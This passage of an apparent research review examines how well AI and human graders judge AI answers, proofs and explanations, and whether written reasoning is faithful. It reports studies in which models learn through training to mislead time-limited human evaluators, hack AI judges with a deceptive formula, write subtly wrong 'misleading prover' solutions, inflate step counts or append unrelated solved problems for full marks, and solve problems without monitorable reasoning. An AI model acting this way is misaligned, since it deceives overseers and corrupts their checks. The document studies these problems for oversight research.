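Two variations on the main experiment are closer to how people use AI graders. In one, six open models reasoned before giving a verdict. Explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points out of 100, compared with about 14 when the models gave a verdict directly. In the other, the researchers merged the answer and its explanation into a single response, as a chatbot normally would, and the increase was 20 to 23 points.

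### Stricter or better at judging

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) ran a similar test without images. Ten AI graders judged answers by the small model Qwen3-8B, first without its reasoning and then with it. The table gives results for 500 factual questions, of which Qwen3-8B answered only 23% correctly. The acceptance rates and d' are calculated from the published percentages.

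| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 58% → 33% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 63% → 76% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 76% → 84% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that weak graders are easily swayed by reasoning, while strong ones can partly use it as evidence. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is doubtful for these questions, because 77% of the answers were wrong and a grader could raise its accuracy just by rejecting more of them. By a rough calculation, all ten graders had a lower d' (a measure of how well they tell right answers from wrong ones) with the reasoning than without it, though some of the drops were small.

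Stricter grading can still be useful. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded answers without the reasoning, 49% of the answers it accepted were right. With the reasoning, 69% were right, but it also rejected nearly half of the right answers.

On grade-school arithmetic, where 94% of the answers were right, leniency instead raised the grader's accuracy. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 75% to 95% when it saw the reasoning, even though it accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning.

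Seeing reasoning sometimes made strong graders stricter, but when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, it made every grader more likely to accept wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible even when its answer is wrong. If so, a grader that isn't misled by a weak model's explanations may still be misled by a strong model's.

### Written proofs

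A written proof is both the answer and the explanation, so it can't be graded by matching a final number against a key. Researchers therefore compare AI graders' verdicts with those of human experts. People who grade proofs usually feel able to give a clear verdict. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) flagged fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain.

An AI grader can agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other. *GTBench* (2026) measured agreement on graph theory proofs with Cohen's kappa, which was 0.48 to 0.64 between an AI grader and each of two experts, and 0.52 to 0.57 between the two experts.

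Agreement can look even better when researchers average the grades. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an AI grader and human experts graded 840 solutions by 14 models. The AI's average grade for each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. This is good evidence that the grader can rank models. But mistakes about individual proofs can cancel out in an average, and the paper recommends that people verify individual grades.

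*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) shows those mistakes more clearly. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for university-level problems. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table compares three of the study's seven AI graders, using figures calculated from the published pass and error rates.

| Grader | Good proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass | d' | c |
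|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 91% | 38% | 2.4 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 75% | 1.3 | 1.3 | −1.3 |

All three graders lean towards accepting proofs. A pass from GPT-5.2 Pro raises the chance that a proof is good from 68% to 83%, while a pass from Llama 4 Maverick raises it only to 73%. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick differ much more in leniency than in their ability to recognise flaws. GPT-5.2 Pro may have had a slight advantage because it drafted the grading criteria that the experts then revised. Stronger models have since replaced all three and may grade better, as Claude Fable 5 did with the physics solutions.

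AI graders can also be too harsh. Gonzalez and colleagues found that AI graders scored combinatorics proofs up to 0.36 points higher than experts did on a scale from 0 to 1, but some scored complex analysis proofs as much as 0.15 points lower. In complex analysis, the AI graders seem to have deducted points when proofs left out standard steps that the experts didn't need written out.

*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares the grades that teaching assistants and an AI model gave to students' proofs. Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 87% of grades for solution quality, while the graduate assistants and the AI grader agreed on only 67%. The AI grader often identified mistakes correctly but penalised them more heavily. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip.

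Both kinds of error could arise because graders rely too much on how complete a proof looks. Such graders would be too harsh on students, who often write brief proofs that are basically right, and too lenient on AI models, whose proofs look complete even when they are wrong.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that an AI grader scored some AI-written competition proofs too high and others too low. Without a reference solution, the grader scored weak proofs an average of 1.7 points too high out of 7. Some of this overscoring is unavoidable, because a proof that deserves close to zero can't be scored much lower than it deserves. But 16 of the 20 largest disagreements involved proofs with a sophisticated presentation and fundamental logical errors. The study also found cases where the grader treated a long stretch of a good proof as unproven because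 of a trivial omission.

Reference solutions help graders recognise polished but wrong proofs, and *RefGrader* (2025) also found that models graded substantially better when they could consult a reference solution. Graders don't have this help with open problems, because no reference solution exists.

According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best cheap open models agree with experts about as well as leading models do, at 1% to 10% of the cost. Combining several verdicts still involves a trade-off between strictness and leniency, because requiring a unanimous vote makes a pass more trustworthy but rejects more good proofs than a majority vote does.

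### Length and polish

AI graders and people both tend to prefer longer explanations. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had 216 people and 14 AI models rate explanations of film recommendations for qualities such as transparency and persuasiveness. Word count correlated with people's ratings at 0.458 and with the models' ratings at 0.506. Both groups also gave higher ratings to text that was harder to read.

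Length alone may not be the cause. The shortest explanations, single sentences of about 28 words, were accurate but received the lowest ratings from both groups, perhaps because they were less informative. Some of the longer ones invented a viewing history for the user because the model that wrote them had not received the real one, yet both groups preferred them. The AI graders saw only three films from the real history, so they could not always have recognised an invention. Wardatzky and colleagues sensibly recommend checking facts separately.

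AI graders can also mistake a well-written explanation for a well-justified one. In *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025), an AI grader and human experts scored explanations of hints for logic problems. They gave similar scores for consistency and clarity, but the AI grader gave higher scores for how well the explanations justified the hints. It also gave an average of 2.47 out of 4 for how well the explanations handled subgoals, compared with the experts' 1.66.

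Tu and colleagues tested fluency directly by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, into a model's reasoning. When the statements came at the beginning, GPT-4o accepted 18% of answers instead of 49%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1% instead of 24%. About 45% of the answers were right, so DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly all of the right ones. When the statements came at the end, GPT-4o accepted 39%. Where the statements appear has no bearing on whether the answer is right, though a grader might reasonably distrust reasoning that includes irrelevant material.

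Some graders are more sensitive to style than others. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, while GPT-5.2 Pro did not. The correlations for the first two were below 0.17, so typesetting explained less than 3% of the variation in their scores.

### Using AI graders alongside people

AI graders can find mistakes that people miss. When the teaching assistants disagreed, it was often because one of them had overlooked an error. The AI grader frequently identified errors correctly, even when its grades were too harsh. A person could use its list of objections and judge for themselves how serious each one is.

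AI graders that became stricter when given Qwen3-8B's reasoning became more lenient when given DeepSeek-V3.1's. If an overseer tests a grader's leniency before relying on it, the test should therefore include explanations from the model the grader will judge.

Adding an AI grader to a human one helps less if the same explanations mislead both. Suppose each grader accepts 40% of wrong answers, and the overseer accepts an answer only if both graders do. Then 16% of wrong answers will get through if the graders' mistakes are independent, and 40% will, the same as with one grader, if they always make the same mistakes. Both graders prefer long, dense text, which suggests that the true figure is somewhere in between.

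Adding more AI graders may not help much either. In the film experiment, the models' rankings of explanations correlated with one another at 0.66 on average, compared with averages of 0.08 to 0.24 for people. People's rankings are noisier because each person rated only eight explanations, but the models still appear to share many of the same preferences. A unanimous vote by AI graders may therefore be much weaker evidence than the same vote by independent graders.

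## Explanations that do not describe how the answer was produced

People and AI graders both accept many wrong answers when the explanation looks right. An overseer who can't judge the individual steps might still infer that an answer is probably right because the explanation describes a sensible way to reach it. That inference depends on the fourth premise of the case for grading explanations, that the explanation is faithful to how the model got the answer.

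### Proofs written after a guess

Suppose a user asks a model whether 8,051 is a prime number. The model memorized in training that it isn't, and answers no. It then writes that it noticed 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. This is a false account of how it got the answer, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051, so the explanation still proves the answer right.

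A second model answers that 8,051 is prime because 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it. If those are the only divisions it tried, its explanation is faithful even though its answer is wrong. It would give the same explanation for 8,053 and be right, because 8,053 happens to be prime.

A reader who can check what an explanation says therefore doesn't need the explanation to describe how the model produced its answer, and can even ask for a proof after the model has answered.

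Faithfulness matters most when the reader can't check the content and has to trust the process. Suppose that a model diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and explains that it saw a cloudy patch in the left lung. A reader with no medical training can't recognise such a patch, but may know that diagnoses based on one are right 95% of the time. Suppose also that the model sometimes relies instead on a label showing which hospital took the X-ray, and is then right only 70% of the time. If its explanation is faithful with probability f, then:

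chance that the diagnosis is right = 0.95f + 0.70(1 − f)

A reader who assumes that f is 1 will expect 5% of the diagnoses to be wrong. If f is really 0.6, 15% will be wrong.

### Planted hints

Researchers can rarely observe how a model reached its answer, so they usually change something and see what happens. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts in which the right option for every sample question was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

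Li, Ma and colleagues, whose study of code reviews included the false bug report described earlier, also tested whether a monitor could tell when a hint that appealed to an authority had changed the answer to a question from MMLU or GPQA. The monitor could do this on a small set of cases, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the test did not show that the written reasoning helped.

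A hint test can show that an explanation left out something important, but an explanation that mentions the planted hint may still omit some other influence. The test also doesn't show whether the answer is right, because a model that follows a correct hint without mentioning it will still give a correct answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that hint tests also become less useful as models improve. If a hint no longer changes a model's answer, researchers have no omission to detect.

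### Editing the reasoning or the question

Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the edited part. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that models depended heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

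In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited the question instead. They had five small open models answer first and explain afterwards, and looked for edits that would make the explanation wrong but leave the answer correct. In one problem, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons, and the model has to give the total. With some stray words in the question, DeepSeek-R1-7B still answered 16, but its explanation treated one of the stray words as a fourth child with 2 balloons and arrived at 18.

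The paper's abstract says that models frequently keep the right answer while producing bad reasoning, but its figures show a smaller effect than that suggests. Inserting words had this effect on an average of 4% to 14% of the questions that each model had originally answered correctly. In 30% to 50% of cases, it made the model's answer wrong, so the answers weren't especially robust either. An AI judge marked the explanation as wrong for about 6% to 23% of the answers that stayed right.

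The researchers chose the inserted words with an optimisation method, but random words also worked, though less often, in the one comparison they report. On grade-school arithmetic problems, Llama-3-8B gave a right answer with a wrong explanation 10.0% of the time when the words were random and 14.7% when they were optimised. Some explanations may therefore have failed simply because the added words made the question confusing.

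These explanations were all written after the answers to justify them, so the experiment is better evidence of how often such justifications go wrong than of whether reasoning written before an answer is faithful.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues tested faithfulness without tricking the model. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict how the model will answer similar questions. For example, if a model predicts heart disease mainly because of a patient's age, a reader who learns this should be able to predict the model's answer for a younger patient with the same symptoms more accurately.

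In each trial, a model answered a question and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then saw a similar question that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. It predicted the first model's answer to that question, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

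If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, or one third.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best models' explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictors' mistakes.

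The explanations apparently contained information that a different model could not have supplied. When a different model explained the same answer, its explanations helped the predictors less, even if that model was stronger. If the original explanations were only plausible stories written to fit the answer, a stronger model should have been able to write them at least as well.

But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

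This method measures how well an explanation predicts the model's answers, whether or not those answers are right. A model that diagnosed heart disease in everyone over 50, and gave that rule as its explanation, would score very well but make many mistakes. A cardiologist would know from this explanation not to trust the diagnosis, but a reader who didn't know the rule was bad could predict the model's next answer perfectly without knowing whether it was right.

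### Reading the answer inside the model

Researchers can sometimes detect which answer a model favours before the model writes it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activity partway through its calculation into probabilities for the next token. After each step of written reasoning, they checked whether the right answer had an internal probability above 0.3 and whether it had appeared in the text so far.

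Across nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems, the two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement varied more by task than by model, and ranged from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning test to 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on a symbolic logic test.

In 58% of the mismatches, the internal signal had already stopped changing, but the model kept writing what looked like further deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps barely changed the accuracy of the final answers, so most of that text probably did not help the model find the answer.

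A student who sees the answer early but writes out the full derivation before stating it would also score badly on this measure, even if every line were sound, so the 61.9% figure doesn't mean that 38.1% of the steps were false. The written check also counts the right answer as soon as it appears in the text, even if the model mentions it only as one possibility, so some mismatches may not reflect hidden decisions.

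Because the measure follows only the right answer, it also misses a case that overseers would particularly like to detect. If a model settles on a wrong answer at the first step and then writes a page of reasoning to support it, both checks stay negative and the steps count as agreement.

Even good evidence that the reasoning influenced the answer may not help a grader. In a study of code reviews, Li, Ma and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with a model's statements that it had found a vulnerability. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This suggests that the stated reasoning was connected to the answer, though the difference is small.

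Three AI judges then graded the reviews. They had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, but they gave only 42% of DeepSeek-14B's reviews the right grade, compared with the 53% they would have got by marking every review correct. Across the three models in the study, the judges marked only 4 of 34 incorrect reviews as incorrect. They could not tell whether the reviews' claims about the code were true, so it didn't matter whether the reviews were faithful.

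### When a model needs its written steps

Written reasoning is more likely to describe how a model got its answer if the model could not have got the answer without it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, needed written steps to keep even a short running total. When a model can solve the problem immediately, it may write the steps only because it was trained to present answers that way.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) show the difference in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using small models they trained from scratch on artificial word problems. One model learned from problems with correct working. Another learned from problems that each came with the working for an unrelated problem, followed by the right answer to the original one. Neither model trained on problems with more than 15 operations.

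| Operations needed | Accuracy after training on correct working | Accuracy after training on unrelated working |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 17.4% |

On short problems, the second model wrote working that had nothing to do with the question and still got the answer right, so it must have found the answer some other way. On long problems, it did little better than the roughly 15% it would have scored by always answering zero, while the model that wrote relevant working still solved most of them.

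Writing out steps before an answer can make a model more accurate even when the steps don't fit the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving a path, a model wrote out a record of a search through the maze in the format of A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm. A model trained on correct records found a right path 79.9% of the time, compared with 10.0% for a model trained to give paths without any record. A third model, trained on mazes paired with records of searches through other mazes, was right 83.3% of the time.

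The third model evidently benefited from writing the record, even though the record described a different maze. One possible reason is that each extra token allowed more internal computation. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the text needs to be consistent rather than meaningful. A grader who tried to follow one of these records would correctly judge it to be nonsense and then reject a path that had a five-in-six chance of being right.

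These models were tiny, and the researchers had trained them to write irrelevant text. The experiments show that useful text can completely misrepresent how a model found its answer, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial models, which learn mostly from relevant reasoning.

Models that learned only from correct working sometimes also wrote faulty working, especially on problems harder than those in their training. In a version of the maze experiment that varied difficulty, 88% of right paths came with a fully valid record on mazes as hard as those in training, and 52% did on the hardest mazes. On the hardest word problems, 31.6% of right answers came with invalid working.

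More than half of the invalid working behind right answers to word problems had correct format and arithmetic and failed only because it used the wrong quantities. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A solution that used the number of manatees where it needed the number of glands would still get the right total. The model may have confused the two quantities, in which case the faulty working would faithfully describe how it got the answer. Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge that their check measures whether the working is valid, not whether it is faithful.

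On unfamiliar problems, these faults make an overseer's bad grade for an explanation weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. If valid working nearly always leads to the right answer, the published figures imply that about 30% of the invalid solutions to the hardest word problems still had right answers.

In tests by Li, Yang and colleagues, written reasoning tended to improve accuracy most on the tasks where the written and internal answers agreed least. This seems to conflict with the idea that reasoning steps are more faithful when the model needs them. But a model may need its first few steps to find the answer, and then continue writing after settling on it. The early steps could be faithful and necessary even if much of the later text is neither.

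### Hard problems solved without written steps

A grader can no longer safely assume that a model needs written steps for any problem that would take a person more than a few minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation. In one test, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty for people, not of how long the models took.

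A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, covers a wider range of tasks. It finds that the tasks Astra completes half the time without written reasoning are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. The uncertainty range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

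Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without written steps. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that this ability improves when initial training makes models better at predicting text, and that some changes to their architecture also help. Developers pursue better prediction anyway because it makes models more capable in general.

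A model that can solve a problem without written steps may still use the steps it writes, so this ability doesn't prove that its explanations are unfaithful, but it does remove one reason to think they are faithful. When DeepSeek-V3 kept a long running total correctly, a reader could infer that the written steps had helped. A reader can't infer that from Astra's solution to a 20-minute problem, because Astra might have had the answer before it wrote the first line.

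Whether an explanation describes how the answer was produced matters little if the reader can check the solution line by line. But if Astra gives only a short account of how it weighed the evidence for a diagnosis, the reader has to trust that the account is accurate. Asking for more detail won't show whether it is, because Astra could write the extra detail after reaching the diagnosis.

An overseer can learn more by running the model again without letting it write any reasoning. If it gives the same answer, it probably didn't need the written steps. If its accuracy on similar questions falls sharply, the steps probably matter, though the maze experiments suggest that the text might be helping for reasons unrelated to what it says. A sharp drop gives the overseer a reason to look for mistakes in the steps, since a mistake there is more likely to have affected the answer. The overseer still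 can't tell from either result whether this particular answer is right.

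## Training models on the grades their explanations receive

The fifth premise of the case for grading explanations is that a good grade is still evidence of a right answer after developers have trained the model on such grades.

### What the training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same question, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes responses like the better ones more likely in future. A common algorithm called GRPO turns each grade into an advantage:

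advantage = (grade − average grade for that question) / standard deviation of those grades

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely. Only differences between responses to the same question matter. If some responses are sound and others aren't, a competent grader's scores will mostly teach the model to reason soundly. But if the model can't yet solve the question, every response may be unsound. The responses then differ in fluency, length, confidence and how well they hide their mistakes, so the algorithm reinforces those traits. The model applies these habits to other questions too, and its wrong answers start to look more like its right ones.

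In an invented example, a solution gets 3 points if it is sound, plus 1 to 6 points for polish, decided by a die roll. The total is capped at 6. Half of the questions are easy, and 50% of the model's solutions to them are sound. The other half are hard, and only 1% of its solutions to them are sound. An answer is right exactly when the solution is sound. The developer keeps the solution with the highest grade, breaking ties at random.

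| | One solution | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers to easy questions | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Right answers to hard questions | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Right answers with the top grade | 67% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| Wrong answers with the top grade | 17% | 87% | 100% |
| Likelihood ratio of a top grade | 4.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Chance that a top-graded answer is right | 58% | 45% | 42% |

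Selecting the highest-graded solution raises overall accuracy from about 26% to 42%, but a top grade is then no longer evidence that the answer is correct. On hard questions, the highest-graded of 100 solutions is nearly always an unsound one that received full marks for polish.

The limit on grades matters because without it, sound solutions could get up to 9 points and unsound ones never more than 6, so the grader could require at least 7. Real graders are closer to the limited case whenever they can find nothing wrong with either a sound solution or an unsound one, because they then have no higher grade to give the sound solution.

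### People with three minutes to check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human graders in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the grades usually come from a reward model that imitates people's judgements. In one task, a model answered a two-option question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each response. In the other task, a model wrote a program. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests.

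The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one specialised in such arguments and one based on people's general preferences between chatbots. They graded programs by whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows the results before and after training.

| | Questions, specialised reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
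|---|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, though the share that were correct barely rose. The second row covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems can't explain the increase.

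After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read but better at passing the evaluators' tests. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed an evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether their outputs were correct, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

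### A dispute about the missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that mistakes in the training set-up caused much of this effect. The software cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. The reward model was given the question, the options and the argument, but none of the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its reward depended on how good the argument sounded.

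Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They also used a newer base model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues reply that cutting text short is common in training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long text.

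The critique makes the original experiment poor evidence about training with a grader who can check the answer, but the experiment is still a good illustration of training with one who can't, which is the situation that worries overseers most. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how many of the improved model's remaining wrong answers people would have accepted. In the invented example, accuracy also rose while the grade stopped being a useful sign of whether an answer was correct.

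The programming result is less vulnerable. The software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

### Training on an AI judge's grades

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with AI judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its grades. They then trained other models on the smaller judges' grades, using GRPO with eight responses per request.

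When models were trained with small judges that graded without reasoning first, their grades from those judges kept rising while their grades from the gold-standard judge started to fall. Models trained with judges that reasoned first earned very high grades from the gold-standard judge, but they did so by learning a formula that deceived the judges, including the gold-standard one, without properly answering the request. A model with 8 billion parameters used this formula to beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1.

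The two kinds of small judge had agreed with the gold standard about equally well before anyone trained a model on their grades. So an overseer can't assume that a judge that does well on a fixed set of responses is safe to use for rewards. These judges graded whole responses to open-ended requests, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the same thing would happen with explanations of answers that are clearly right or wrong.

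### Prover-verifier games

One remedy is to keep retraining the grader on whatever fools it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school mathematics problems and an answer key. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be right. The prover has two roles. As the helpful prover, it should write convincing solutions with right answers, and as the misleading prover, convincing solutions with wrong answers. Each round has three steps:

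1. Train a fresh verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover in both roles against this verifier.
3. Add the new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, to the training data for the next round.

The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role:

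- Above average, with an answer that suits the role: score − average
- Above average, with an answer that doesn't suit the role: average − score
- Average or below: −1

Rewarding a prover for being convincing only when its answer matched its assigned role was simpler but worked less well. The two provers developed recognisably different styles, so a verifier could learn to identify which prover wrote a solution instead of checking the mathematics.

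Over the rounds, the misleading prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the misleading prover correctly works out that Shawna is 9 but writes that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, does all the arithmetic correctly, and answers 75. A reader can reject the first solution by checking the arithmetic, but has to reread the question to reject the second.

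Kirchner and colleagues then had 75 people judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each. Training a model only to get right answers made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many errors in judging them as in judging the original model's. After the game, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model, and people judged its solutions about as accurately as the original's.

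The improvement came with a smaller gain in accuracy, which the researchers call a legibility tax. The game raised accuracy only half as much as training for right answers alone, to about 60% rather than 80%.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, whether or not its answer was correct. In early rounds, the prover learned to score well while its accuracy fell below 20%, a direct failure of the fifth premise. Retraining the verifier on these solutions delayed the failure, and some verifiers eventually withstood the whole training run. However, in a small pilot study, people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. The answer key therefore seems important for the prover's reward as well as the verifier's training.

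### One model to solve and another to explain

The legibility tax may arise because a model has to find the answer and persuade a verifier in the same text. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) separate the two jobs. They first train a solver only to answer correctly. A translator then rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the solver's answer. A misleading translator argues for a wrong answer, and the verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

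| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could not have lost much accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less reliable because Kim and Lee reproduced the game with different models and did not let the prover reason before writing its solution. They acknowledge that this could also have caused the prover's low accuracy.

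Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their samples gives reason to doubt it. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the translator notes the 42, calculates 3 × 42 = 126, and writes the correct answer, 168, without showing the addition. The misleading translator shows the same two steps and answers 126, which appears to follow more directly from them. The verifier may have learned to fill in the missing addition, but a person in a hurry might not think to add the two numbers.

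The solver was wrong 43% of the time, and the translator had to explain those answers too. Kim and Lee's reward penalises the more convincing of these explanations, but gives an even larger penalty to any that the verifier scores below average. The reward therefore does little to train the translator to make wrong answers look wrong, so an overseer has to rely on the verifier to catch them.

### Grading every step

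Another approach is to reward each step, so that a model can't earn full marks for a polished argument that contains one bad inference. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes how Lightman and colleagues trained a reward model in 2023 on people's labels for individual steps. This model outperformed those that score only the complete response, and later researchers automated the labelling.

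The effect depends on what the labels mean. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses labels that identify the first wrong step. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead scores a partial solution by its chance of leading to the right answer:

qₜ = P(final answer is right | question and steps 1 to t)

Researchers can estimate a step's chance of leading to the right answer by having a model finish the solution from that step several times. If 8 of 10 attempts reach the right answer, the step scores 0.8. Crossing out both sixes in 16/64 would score close to 1, because this invalid step happens to give the correct answer, 1/4, while a sound first step on a very hard problem could score close to 0. Training on these scores rewards progress towards right answers, but it can also reward flawed reasoning that a grader is supposed to catch.

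Automatic labels can also be wrong by the standard they are meant to apply. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that correcting noisy labels raised the F1 score for detecting wrong steps by up to 27 percentage points. F1 falls with both missed errors and false alarms.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a reward model without step labels. The model writes a verdict on each step and on the final answer, but only the final-answer verdict affects its reward. This should encourage careful checking when the model needs the steps to judge the answer. But if the model can solve the problem on its own, it could earn the full reward without reading the steps.

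Even accurate step scores can reward the wrong thing, depending on how the developer combines them. Suppose that three of a solution's four steps are correct, for an average of 0.75. Adding six trivial but true steps raises the average to 0.9 without fixing the mistake. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that models inflated their step counts when the reward included an average over steps. With another formula, they learned to put everything into a single step. When the reward model scored only the whole response, they attempted the problem, failed, then appended a different problem with its solution and received full marks for it. A developer who has an answer key can also reward correct answers, but step grades are most appealing when there is no answer key.

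### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

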